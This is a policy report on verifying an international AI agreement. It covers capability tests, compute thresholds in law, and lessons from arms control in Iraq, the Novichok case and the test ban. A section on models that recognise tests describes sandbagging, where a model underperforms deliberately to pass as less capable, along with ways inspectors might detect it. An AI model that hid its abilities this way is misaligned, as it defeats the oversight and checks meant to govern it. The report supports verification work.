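Some large gains also have innocent explanations, and distillation is the most likely. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained existing Qwen models on R1's outputs. The version with 7 billion parameters got 92.8 per cent on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, close to R1's own 97.3 per cent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it got 49.1 per cent, compared with R1's 71.5. Distillation or narrow tuning may therefore explain an excess on one kind of test, but they are less likely to explain an excess across many unrelated tests.

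The declaration must also cover more than the final training run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* points out that companies also use computing to run experiments, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. If a developer declared only the final run, a model that had learned from a large unreleased one would seem unusually capable for the amount of computing declared.

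Inspectors could also watch for changes in the whole field's rate of progress. In simulations, a method developed by Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling in that rate within two to three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38 per cent of cases where there was none. When applied to real scores, it found that progress had nearly doubled in speed from about April 2024. Reasoning models arrived that September. According to Epoch AI, the leading score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. A new way of training can evidently show up in test scores, although developers had already announced this one.

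### Getting access to the right system

Scher acknowledges that such tests fail when development is entirely secret, though they could work if developers gave inspectors access before releasing a model. Inspectors would depend on a whistleblower or an intelligence agency to tell them that an undisclosed model existed.

A declared developer could also give inspectors a weaker model than the one it uses. Baker and colleagues argue that, whatever the exact rules, much of verification consists of identifying which models, data and code someone used, so that inspectors can test them. Inspectors would therefore need to supplement the tests with methods for checking what ran inside the data centre, such as re-execution.

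### Why a failed test proves little

A good test result shows that a system has an ability, provided it had not already seen the answers, but a bad result is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. A system that succeeds at a task in 1 per cent of independent attempts would fail 100 attempts in a row 37 per cent of the time. Yet someone who could make 10,000 attempts, and could recognise a success, would expect to find about 100 successes.

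Measured capability also depends on the test conditions. When METR, a non-profit that measures what frontier models can do, evaluated several DeepSeek and Qwen models, it limited how much text each could produce. It expected a higher limit to make little difference except for Qwen2.5-72B, which it had trouble running for longer because the service providing the model was unreliable. That model's result is therefore best read as a minimum. Better instructions, extra tools or further training can also raise a system's performance after an inspection.

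Scher writes that it is not currently feasible to establish an upper bound on an AI system's capabilities. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* argues that a model's average accuracy on a benchmark reveals little about its abilities beyond the test. An agreement could forbid any system that passes a certain test, but inspectors could not certify that a system that failed it was harmless.

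### Models that recognise tests

A developer could train a model to do badly in tests, or the model might recognise a test and do badly without anyone intending it. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. Scher, citing 2026 reports by Anthropic and Meta, writes that models are increasingly aware of being tested and that the field lacks methods robust to this. METR warns that its own set-up is not robust to sandbagging, and gave the same warning in its April 2025 report on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

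Sandbagging matters more under a treaty than in the market, because a developer close to a legal limit would want its model to score low. A company that sells a model wants it to score well, so today's published scores are more likely to be too high than too low.

Inspectors have some ways to detect deliberate underperformance. Epoch AI's formula predicts how a weaker system should do on each benchmark. If a system with an ECI of 150 scored 20 percentage points lower on every benchmark, its WeirdML score would match an ECI of 140, but its ARC-AGI score would match a considerably higher one. Such a mismatch could prompt further questions, though abilities are also uneven in models that haven't been made to underperform. If inspectors have the weights, they can train a copy of the model on similar tasks to see whether hidden ability emerges. But they would need to know how to train it, so this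 method depends on the design.

### A test comes after the system exists

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) quotes the former US defence official Paul Nitze, who wanted verification to detect a significant violation "in time to respond effectively". Tests of a finished model may come too late, because its developer could already have used it or copied it to another site.

Inspectors could get an earlier warning by testing saved copies of a model during training. The slope that Ho and colleagues measured implies that a model trained with a tenth of the computation should score about 9 points lower. In a 100-day run, inspectors could test such a copy after 10 days and have 90 days left to act. This is only a rough guide, since the slope comes from finished models and a partly trained one may do worse.

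Other designs might give less warning. A program search, for example, could run for months without producing anything useful, then find a program that works. Inspectors would have no steadily improving model to test along the way.

### Do tests for language models suit other designs?

The hybrid, diffusion and evolution-strategy language models built so far all take in and produce text, so they can take the same tests as a transformer. A system with a different kind of input or output may fail those tests for reasons unrelated to its ability, as even some conventional models do. Denain, in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, reports that some models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did worse than random guessing on GPQA Diamond because they misunderstood the format of the questions.

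Epoch AI also requires at least four benchmark results between 10 and 90 per cent, after adjustment, before it includes a system in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A symbolic program that proved difficult theorems but could not read ordinary questions might therefore have no ECI score. A brain-like system that learned from experience might do badly on the first day and very well after a month of practice, so inspectors would need to measure how quickly it learned as well as what it already knew.

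Testing such systems on the outcomes that governments fear would make more sense. Inspectors could test, for example, whether a system can find a serious flaw in software, and let engineers build whatever connection it needs to attempt the task. The system's developer would probably have to help build that connection, and could do it badly on purpose.

The alarm has another problem with unconventional designs, because its prediction comes from conventional models. An analog device may not even have an agreed figure for C. Inspectors could still compare the system's score with the scores of known systems, but they could not say how surprising the score was.

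### Can outside effects reveal a hidden system?

Inspectors who have no access to a system may still see its effects. A hidden AI might break into computer networks, produce scientific results or run a commercial product. To infer a covert programme from such an effect, analysts would have to establish that an AI caused it, that no known AI could have done so, and who was running the system.

It can be difficult even to establish whether an AI was responsible for an achievement. Mittelsteadt, who writes mainly about military systems such as drones, observes that AI algorithms leave "no obvious visible markers", so it is hard to tell whether a person or an AI is in control. A talented team or a rented commercial model could explain many striking achievements.

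Suppose that analysts see a 1 per cent chance that a state has a hidden advanced system. They then discover a cyber operation that they would expect with a probability of 50 per cent if the system existed and 5 per cent if it did not. The chance that it exists becomes:

0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 9 per cent

That would justify looking harder, but it is far too weak to support an accusation.

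The most useful clue in a cyber operation might be its scale, such as hundreds of simultaneous intrusions that each adapt to their target. But attackers try to hide their identity, so analysts would need other intelligence to link the operation to a particular data centre. Scientific results usually have named authors and other scientists can check them, but a correct proof looks much the same whether a person or an AI found it. An institute that suddenly solved problems in several unrelated fields would justify an inspection. Products are the easiest to attribute because companies put their names on them and outsiders can test them, but a covert programme has little reason to sell its best system.

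Regular tests of known models would help with all of these. If commercial models can already do what the analysts observed, the analysts don't need to assume a hidden model exists. The comparison would be more informative under a treaty that stopped legal AI from improving, since anything well beyond that fixed level would stand out.

### DeepSeek in December 2024 and January 2025

DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. In November 2023, it had already released an open language model that took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. Outsiders also knew that reasoning models worked, because OpenAI had released o1-preview in September 2024.

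R1 scored an impressive 139.3 on the ECI, 3 points below OpenAI's o1, which came out the month before. Epoch AI's margins of error for the two scores overlap. V3's score of 136.5 is less certain, because Epoch AI gives the same figure to the original and to an improved version from March 2025.

The amount of computation used to train R1 was more surprising. Epoch AI estimates that it was a tenth of o1's, although its figure for o1 is speculative. It also thinks many claims about how cheap R1 was are overstated. The contrast with Grok 3 is better documented. Grok 3 came out a month after R1 and scored about the same, but took 88 times as much computation.

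DeepSeek's method was also partly new. The company had developed its own techniques, including GRPO, a way of training models by reward. But reasoning was already known to be possible, and several other companies produced reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes with several times less computation.

The surprise was therefore mainly that a known company had needed so little computing to come close to a known level of ability. How surprising that is depends on the comparison. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's non-reasoning models were only 2.3 times as efficient as those of small developers, a difference that is not statistically significant. For Microsoft they estimate 60.5 times, which is consistent with Phi-4's large excess in the table above.

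DeepSeek published R1's weights, so anyone could test the model as soon as it came out. If the company had kept R1 private, outsiders could not have measured its ability, however good their tests were.

### What do tests add when the inputs are unknown?

When inspectors can't estimate a programme's inputs because its hardware is unfamiliar or its records are unreliable, a test may be the only direct evidence of what its system can do. If an agreement forbids a specific dangerous ability, a single convincing demonstration can establish a violation without any estimate of FLOP. If the system performs poorly, it may still have the ability, so inspectors would still have to search for undeclared chips and interview staff.

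Testing openly available models also helps inspectors search for hidden programmes, because it shows how much efficiency is already possible. If R1's apparent 13- to 70-fold efficiency gain held for the example run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, that run would need about 2,100 to 11,000 H100s instead of 145,000. Inspectors who had tested R1 would know to look for much smaller sites, even if they did not understand why it was so efficient.

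## How did earlier arms control cope with unexpected technical routes?

Weapons inspectors have had to deal with unfamiliar technical routes before. Iraq enriched uranium by a method most experts considered obsolete, Soviet chemists developed nerve agents that no treaty listed, and American physicists worked out how to muffle an underground nuclear explosion.

### Iraq's calutrons

Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that nuclear weapons need, and weapons programmes usually raise that share to about 90 per cent. In the 1980s, specialists expected any country that tried this in secret to use gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate lighter atoms from heavier ones.

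The United States had also used electromagnetic isotope separation during the Second World War. Its machines, called calutrons, fired charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bent the path of the lighter atoms more sharply and so separated them from the heavier ones. The United States later gave the method up for a more economical one. According to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*, American analysts had discounted the possibility that Iraq was using calutrons because the wartime machines had been slow and inefficient.

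Iraq began work on calutrons, which enrich uranium electromagnetically, in 1982. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, an account by two of the inspectors, Davis and Kay, describes how Iraqi engineers started from unclassified wartime data and added modern electronics. The method suited a country with plenty of cheap electricity, and its components were ordinary laboratory equipment that no export control covered. Iraqi officials said they had rejected another method, gaseous diffusion, partly because buying the supplies would have attracted attention. The wish to stay hidden therefore influenced Iraq's choice of technology. Scher cites no such case in AI.

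Davis and Kay estimate that the programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and cost perhaps $5–10 billion, including work on other enrichment methods and on the bomb itself. The main calutron plant, at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, had a 175 MW substation, close to the 200 MW that the example training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need on H100s.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Iraq twice a year but saw only the declared parts of its Tuwaitha research centre. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, puts those parts at little more than a quarter of the site. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were testing calutrons in other buildings there.

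The 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, partly by chance. Analysts had thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge or missile plant. Early in the war, an American aircraft that had been diverted from another mission hit its largest building, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council ordered the country to declare its weapons programmes and gave inspectors the right to go anywhere.

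The first inspection team, in May 1991, was looking for centrifuges and found none at Tarmiya. Iraq claimed the site was a transformer factory, but the team noticed that the electricity supply was far too large for one. Then an Iraqi engineer defected and said he had worked on a huge electromagnetic project. Aerial photographs showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs near Tuwaitha, and veterans of the American calutron programme studied pictures of the buildings at Tarmiya.

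On 28 June, inspectors arrived without warning at a military compound near Fallujah. The guards kept them out, but some inspectors climbed a water tower and saw about 100 trucks leaving at the back. Others drove round the compound, caught up with the convoy and photographed the calutron magnets, despite coming under fire. Iraq declared its enrichment programmes on 7 July.

By then Tarmiya had run eight of a planned 70 calutrons and produced about 600 grams of uranium, enriched to an average of only 4 per cent. At full capacity it could have supplied enough uranium for one or two bombs a year. Davis and Kay estimate that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb, though they don't know whether it could have made all 70 machines work as designed. The case is therefore better evidence that monitors can overlook an old method than that the method would have worked.

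Iraq kept its calutrons secret for about nine years, which also suggests caution about the leak model. If each of 27,000 insiders had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the programme in a given year, there would have been a leak every four or five months on average. Many of the workers probably didn't know what they were building, and those who did had reason to fear the government.

Analysts knew about the site at Tarmiya but misunderstood it because they were looking for centrifuges. A verifier who finds an unexplained building with a very large power supply should therefore ask what it is for, even if it looks nothing like an AI data centre.

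### What the IAEA changed

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors mostly checked that the nuclear material a state had declared was still there, and paid little attention to whether the state had declared everything. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, blame both the standard agreement and the way the agency applied it. Inspectors had routine access only to agreed points inside declared facilities. A state did not have to report a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could legally finish most of the construction in secret. The agency could request a special inspection elsewhere, but had never done so in Iraq. At least one government suspected the Iraqi site at Tarmiya before the 1991 Gulf War, but Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the agency could have acted on that suspicion.

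Some reforms needed no new treaty. In 1992 the agency's governing board required states to report designs for new plants earlier, and inspectors began wiping surfaces to collect dust, which laboratories can analyse particle by particle. If a particle has a higher proportion of uranium-235 than natural uranium, someone has enriched uranium there or brought in enriched material, whatever the enrichment method.

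Other reforms needed new legal powers. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), usually called the Additional Protocol, requires a state to:

- report government-backed research related to the nuclear fuel cycle, even if it involves no nuclear material;
- describe every building on a nuclear site;
- report exports of specialised equipment;
- outline its nuclear plans for the next ten years.

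Inspectors can visit any place on a declared site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can also ask to take environmental samples at any location they name. In return, a state can demand "managed access", which lets it protect commercial secrets as long as inspectors can still resolve the question that prompted the visit.

The protocol combines broad duties with specific lists. The *1998 Protocol Addl to Safeguards Agreement Annexes* (1998) now requires states to declare the manufacture of electromagnetic isotope separators. This rule would catch another programme like Iraq's, but it exists only because Iraq had already used such separators. The duty to report research is more useful against a method that nobody has thought of, since it applies whatever kind of machine is used. But a government running a secret programme would lie about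 its research too, so inspectors would still need a tip or a suspicious sample.

Joining the protocol is voluntary. It was in force in 141 states by March 2023, according to the IAEA's *Additional Protocol*. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty could choose which measures to accept. China and Russia accepted only those that help reveal activities in states without nuclear weapons. China would have to accept far more inspection under an AI agreement.

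### Novichok and the general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 covers chemicals that are not on its lists. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and holds types and quantities consistent with that purpose. Under this rule, known as the general purpose criterion, a waterworks can legally use chlorine to treat water, but putting chlorine in a bomb is illegal. The rule also bans any newly invented nerve agent as a weapon, without the treaty having to be updated.

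The convention also lists chemicals in schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check. Schedule 1 contains the most dangerous chemicals with few or no peaceful uses. A state can hold no more than one tonne of them in total and must declare where it makes them.

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War, and Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the programme, revealed its existence in the Russian press in 1992. The Chemical Weapons Convention banned the agents as weapons, but its schedules still left them out, so inspectors had no routine duty to look for them.

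In March 2018, someone in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok agent to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. The British government blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, confirmed the type of poison.

That October, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding the agents to Schedule 1, according to OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia objected at first, but relented when other states accepted its proposal for further additions. The member states adopted both proposals on 27 November 2019, the first time they had updated the schedules. A second decision, OPCW's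 *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), stresses the importance of keeping the lists up to date with existing risks.

The additions took effect on 7 June 2020, according to Costanzi Research's *CWC Schedule 1 amendment*. The formal process had taken less than 20 months, but almost 28 years had passed since Mirzayanov's disclosure, so the delay was mostly political. Listing a chemical also has a drawback, because it identifies the chemical to anyone who might want to make it.

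The general purpose criterion worked as law, since nobody could claim that an unlisted nerve agent was a legal weapon, but it did not help anyone find the agents. A whistleblower revealed the programme, and an attempted murder made governments act. The broad ban on superintelligence in MIRI's draft treaty would have the same weakness against an unconventional AI programme.

### Muffled explosions and the test ban

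Negotiators in the test-ban talks of the late 1950s hoped to detect underground nuclear tests with seismometers, which record earthquakes. In 1959 the physicist Albert Latter and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described an unexpected, theoretical way to cheat. They calculated that testing in a large underground cavity could make the explosion much harder to detect.

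An explosion packed tightly in rock crushes the rock around it and sends out a strong seismic wave. In a big enough cavity, the pressure spreads over a much larger surface, so the rock flexes instead of breaking and the wave is weaker. Latter's team predicted that this effect, called decoupling, could reduce the signal by a factor of about 300.

The United States tested the idea in December 1966, in an experiment called Sterling. It set off a nuclear device equivalent to 380 tons of TNT in a cavity that an earlier, larger explosion had left in a Mississippi salt dome. The signal was about 70 times weaker than the same device would have produced in solid salt. This was less than a quarter of the predicted reduction, but it still made the explosion look like one of about five tons on a seismometer.

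According to Daley (2026) in *Proving the Negative*, an article on the lessons of arms control for AI, the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963 came down largely to how many inspections to allow each year. Seismologists could not always tell a nuclear test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

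The difference between three and seven visits somewhat affected the chance of finding a secret test. Suppose that instruments recorded 50 ambiguous tremors in a year, one of which was a secret test, and that inspectors chose which sites to visit at random. Three visits would give them a 6 per cent chance of finding the test, and seven a 14 per cent chance. If five of the 50 were tests, the chances of finding at least one would be about 28 and 55 per cent. In practice, inspectors would do better by going to the most suspicious sites first.

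But no calculation could determine which of these chances was good enough. Daley calls both numbers political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept, and adds that every inspection was also an opportunity to spy. Negotiators also disagreed about other matters, including inspection procedures. The treaty they signed later in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal.

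Decoupling remained an issue in later debates about a complete test ban. Opponents of a ban assumed that a cheat could easily find suitable rock, dig the cavity and contain the explosion. Supporters pointed out that these steps would be difficult and that being caught would have serious consequences. The required volume grows in proportion to the size of the explosion, so a 10-kiloton test would need a cavity about 26 times as large as one for Sterling's device.

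Scientists made more progress by working together. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect explosions, and negotiators used its ideas in the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

### What is effective verification?

Governments that insisted on detecting every possible violation would never sign anything. American officials came to use a more modest standard, effective verification, which Paul Nitze put in its best-known form in 1988, when the Senate was considering a treaty to eliminate medium-range missiles. It requires that the verifier detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the cheat its benefit. In other words:

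time to detect + time to respond < time until the violation matters

Verification does not need to detect violations that never matter. For example, a government might accept missing a nuclear test with a yield of a few tons if it believed a rival could learn little from one.

Nuclear inspectors have a similar rule. Their formal aim, quoted by Rosenthal and colleagues, is the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA sets a significant quantity at 25 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly what a first bomb might take. At full capacity, Tarmiya would have needed one to two years to produce that much.

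Wasil and colleagues apply the same idea to AI, and want violations detected before a state gains any meaningful unauthorised advantage. If a forbidden training run lasts 100 days and governments need 30 to respond, inspectors have 70 days to find it. Daley argues that discovery after the developer has trained and copied the model is informative but too late to serve as a warning, and therefore wants monitoring throughout training.

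How much a verifier can safely miss depends on the danger. Plan A could tolerate a small covert project as long as it stayed behind the legal ones. Under a halt like MIRI's, one successful violation may be too many, so verification would have to come much closer to detecting every violation.

### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Iraq's experience is the most applicable to AI. Analysts dismissed calutrons as uneconomical, but a government that wants a weapon can ignore cost. Verifiers could make the same mistake with an AI method that companies have rejected as too slow. Thorne observes that computers and better magnets had improved calutrons since the 1940s, so their old reputation was a poor guide. Verifiers could therefore regularly test neglected AI methods on current chips.

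An efficiency gain also resembles decoupling because both reduce the signal a violation produces. But decoupling a larger nuclear test requires a larger cavity, which is itself a signal, while a better algorithm requires no extra construction and anyone who has it can reuse it without extra effort.

Nuclear verification has three advantages that AI verification lacks. First, a bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which someone has to mine, process and store. The closest equivalent in AI is advanced chips, which are also scarce, but legal businesses use millions of them. Second, enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can find in dust. An algorithm leaves no such residue, although running it uses electricity and may leave records on a computer. Third, the amount of material needed for a bomb stays fairly constant, whereas the computation needed for a given AI capability keeps falling.

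Disarmament is also harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. In Iraq, inspectors crushed centrifuge rotors, cut up the magnets and sent highly enriched uranium out of the country. Davis and Kay warned that Iraqi scientists still knew how to restart the programme, but the scientists would have needed new equipment and material. If a covert AI programme has copied its finished model to another site, destroying the data centre does not remove the model, and a few ordinary computers may be enough to store it.

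The inspectors in Iraq also had exceptional powers, which the Security Council gave them after the country's military defeat. No one can impose such inspections on the United States or China.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, rejects the comparison more broadly. It argues that arms control counts and caps weapons, while AI is a general-purpose capability, and that states compete over inputs such as computing, chip factories, talent and energy. This is a good objection to treating an AI model like a missile, but a weaker one to proposals for counting chips, which track some of the inputs the institute lists. AI's many uses do make inspection more intrusive, however, since the same chips may serve a hospital, a bank and an army.

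### Does better monitoring expose more secrets?

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, centres his argument on this. He considers an agreement to prevent surprises, under which the United States and China would declare and monitor training runs above a threshold but could still carry them out. He thinks both might want such an agreement if neither expected a small lead in AI to become a lasting monopoly.

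To check such an agreement, a monitor might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same information also reveals how quickly a state could assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how its leading laboratory works. By contrast, a fixed missile silo is easy to recognise from outside. Daley compares AI with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Inspectors there may see valuable processes unrelated to weapons.

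Better analysis increases the risk of spying because a rival can learn more from the same monitoring data. If a site reported every day how many of its chips were idle, a rival could use AI tools to combine a year of reports with satellite images, job advertisements and publications, and work out the laboratory's schedule. It could also keep the data and learn more from them later. Daley describes a loop in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, the restrictions leave more doubt, and politicians use that doubt to demand even more intrusive checks. Better monitoring could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

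This mechanism is plausible, but Daley does not measure its strength, and a check can be designed to weaken it. A daily answer of "within the limit" reveals much less than a count of idle chips. Cankaya similarly proposes that isolated computers examine the data and release only a short verdict. Daley uses the term "filterability" for the requirement that the inspected side be able to confirm that the monitor has collected only what it needs to check the claim. He cites a demonstration on six limited tasks but regards filterability against a hostile state as conjecture.

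Unconventional designs are a particularly hard case for filterability, because a review for novel methods has to examine what the owner most wants to protect.

Daley suggests starting joint tests before governments take fixed positions, as the seismologists did, but in much shorter cycles. The seismologists took two decades, and Daley thinks AI does not allow that much time. The tests would measure what each system detects, what information it leaks and how soon it gives warning. Researchers would also test possible ways to cheat and publish the remaining uncertainty but not the methods, so that opponents could not treat every imaginable evasion as proof that verification is hopeless. Shih and colleagues also discuss how the United States and China could develop verification technology that both trust.

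## Can rules be written that do not depend on a known design?

Inspectors could find a programme, understand exactly what it was doing and still have no violation to report, because the people who drafted the rule had a different kind of AI in mind. A rule can draw its line by the amount of training computation, the abilities of a particular model, the size of the developer, the type of hardware or the subject of the research. These approaches give different answers in two invented cases:

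- **The brain-like system.** A laboratory uses 10^23 FLOP to train a system modelled on the brain, and it matches the leading language models.
- **The analog model.** A company trains and runs a large language model on analog or optical chips. On digital chips, the same training would take 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Nobody is known to have built either. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed could train the brain-like system in about five months, and MIRI's draft treaty leaves clusters of that size unmonitored.

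### Compute thresholds in law

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Its provider must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* still has that figure in its text as of 27 July 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" and includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These thresholds are 10 and 100 times the draft treaty's Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. By the estimate given earlier, Nemotron 3 Ultra exceeds the treaty's threshold but falls below both legal ones.

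The EU also uses a lower threshold to decide which models are general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set this threshold at more than 10^23 FLOP, for models that can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines are not binding and allow exceptions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and an unusually versatile model is general-purpose even if it falls below the threshold.

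According to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, developers can estimate the computation either by tracking how much they used their chips or by working out the number of operations from the model's architecture. For a conventional model, the two results should roughly agree. But regulators in the EU, the United States and Britain have relied on developers' own figures, and Ansari finds that none of these regulators has an independent technical way to check the figures.

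An unfamiliar design also makes it unclear which operations to count. Suppose only 1 in 100 of the brain-like system's artificial neurons is active at any moment. If engineers count only the operations that active neurons trigger, the training total is 10^23 FLOP, far below the EU's higher threshold. If they count every connection at every step, as they would for an ordinary network, the total is 10^25 FLOP, which is right at the threshold.

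Analog hardware is harder still, because it performs neither integer nor floating-point operations. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 analog devices can do a million multiplications and about as many additions in a single physical step. A regulator could count that as no operations, as one, or as the two million a digital chip would need. Only the last method would put the analog model over California's threshold. The draft treaty's 16-bit equivalents come closest to this method, but negotiators would still have to decide how to treat a noisy analog result.

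### Computing that thresholds leave out

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between training computation and risk is too unstable to base regulation on. According to Ansari's summary in *Beyond Training* (2026), she considers thresholds shortsighted partly because they ignore improvements made after training.

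Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, want to repair thresholds instead. They examined the AI Act and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, that required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. They found four techniques that such rules could miss and suggested a correction for each:

| Technique | What the developer does | Suggested correction |
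|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains an existing model further | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training computation |
| Model reuse | Uses an existing model to help train a new one, as in distillation | Allow for a saving of up to 10 times |
| Model expansion | Enlarges a trained model instead of starting again | Allow for a saving of 20–76% |
| Extra inference | Lets the finished model compute for longer on each task | Treat 100 to 1,000 times more inference as replacing about 100 times as much training |

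Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their figures come from experiments not designed to measure these savings, but regulators can still use them in calculations. EU practice is less strict on a related point. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation.

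Extra inference is the most awkward of the four, because it adds nothing to the training total. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb:

effective training computation = C × F^0.7

C is the computation actually used in training, and F is how many times more computation than usual the model spends on each task. With C at 10^24 FLOP and F at 10,000, the model performs like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. A model well below both legal thresholds would perform like one well above them. If the rule held for the brain-like system, which has a C of 10^23 FLOP, the same F would make it perform like a model trained with about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold.

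The rule is rough. Pistillo and Villalobos's figures are broadly consistent with it, but the two estimates are not independent because Ord relies partly on earlier work by Villalobos. The rule also comes from conventional AI systems, and nobody knows whether a brain-like one would benefit as much from longer computation. Ord adds that with many methods, more inference stops helping beyond some point, though developers were quickly finding ways to raise that limit.

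Adding inference to the threshold would change what the law regulates. A model is currently either above the threshold or below it, but under the new rule the same model could be exempt when it answers a simple question and regulated when it spends a week on a hard one. As a compromise, Ord suggests a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to make good use of extra inference. He concedes that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

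### Can lawmakers simply revise the number?

Defenders of thresholds reply that the number is only a first filter. The Commission calls training computation an imperfect proxy, but considers it the most suitable criterion for now because providers can estimate it fairly easily. Ansari similarly concludes in *Beyond Training* that thresholds are useful for selecting models to examine but can't govern what happens after training.

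*Part III* of a series on security features for AI chips (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) adds that better methods help large developers too. Regulators could therefore keep moving the threshold to follow the most advanced models, and use those models to prepare defences against smaller ones. This reply suits a regime like Plan A, in which legal AI continues to improve, but under a halt regulators would have no advancing legal models to follow.

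Revision is also slower in practice than in theory. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, makes this necessary. Yet in April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

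The pressure has mostly been to raise the compute threshold above 10^25 FLOP. About 20 models had passed that level by the end of 2024, Bertuzzi reported that tens more would soon follow, and Ansari cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10^26. An efficient unconventional design would be a reason to lower it. A single threshold can't be relied on to exclude conventional models of little concern and still catch an unconventional model of great concern, because the unconventional model may need no more computation than the others.

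An early draft of California's Senate Bill 1047, from May 2024, included a way round this. It also covered any model trained with enough computation to be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. As methods improved, the amount of computation needed to qualify would have fallen. Legislators removed this provision, and the governor vetoed the final bill that September. The provision might have covered the brain-like system, but only if its developer could reasonably have expected that level of performance from 10^23 FLOP. With a new design, that may be impossible to predict before training.

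### Designating individual models

The AI Act already lets the Commission designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, regardless of the threshold, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high impact capabilities. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists.

Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider. Prighter's *Annex XIII* starts with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, the training computation, and the kinds of input and output. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* also mentions the model's autonomy, the tools it can use, and how many businesses and individuals use it. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

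The third item is especially useful for the analog model because it lets the Commission judge the scale of training from its estimated cost, duration or energy use, without converting analog currents into FLOP. Cost is probably the best of these measures, since the appeal of such hardware is its low energy use.

The brain-like system is a harder case. Its parameters, data and computation might all look modest, so the Commission would have to rely on what the system can do. It would first have to establish that the system was general-purpose, because exactly 10^23 FLOP does not exceed the lower threshold. It could do so under the exception for unusually versatile models. The AI Act Service Desk notes that autonomy or tool use can be decisive in a designation, which also helps with a small but capable system.

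Designation therefore covers both cases on paper, but the Commission must know that a model exists before it can designate it. A hidden system has no registered users, and its developer won't volunteer test results. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Ansari cites an analysis concluding that the Act does apply, with narrow exceptions, to AI systems a company uses only internally, but there is still little detail on how regulators would apply it to them.

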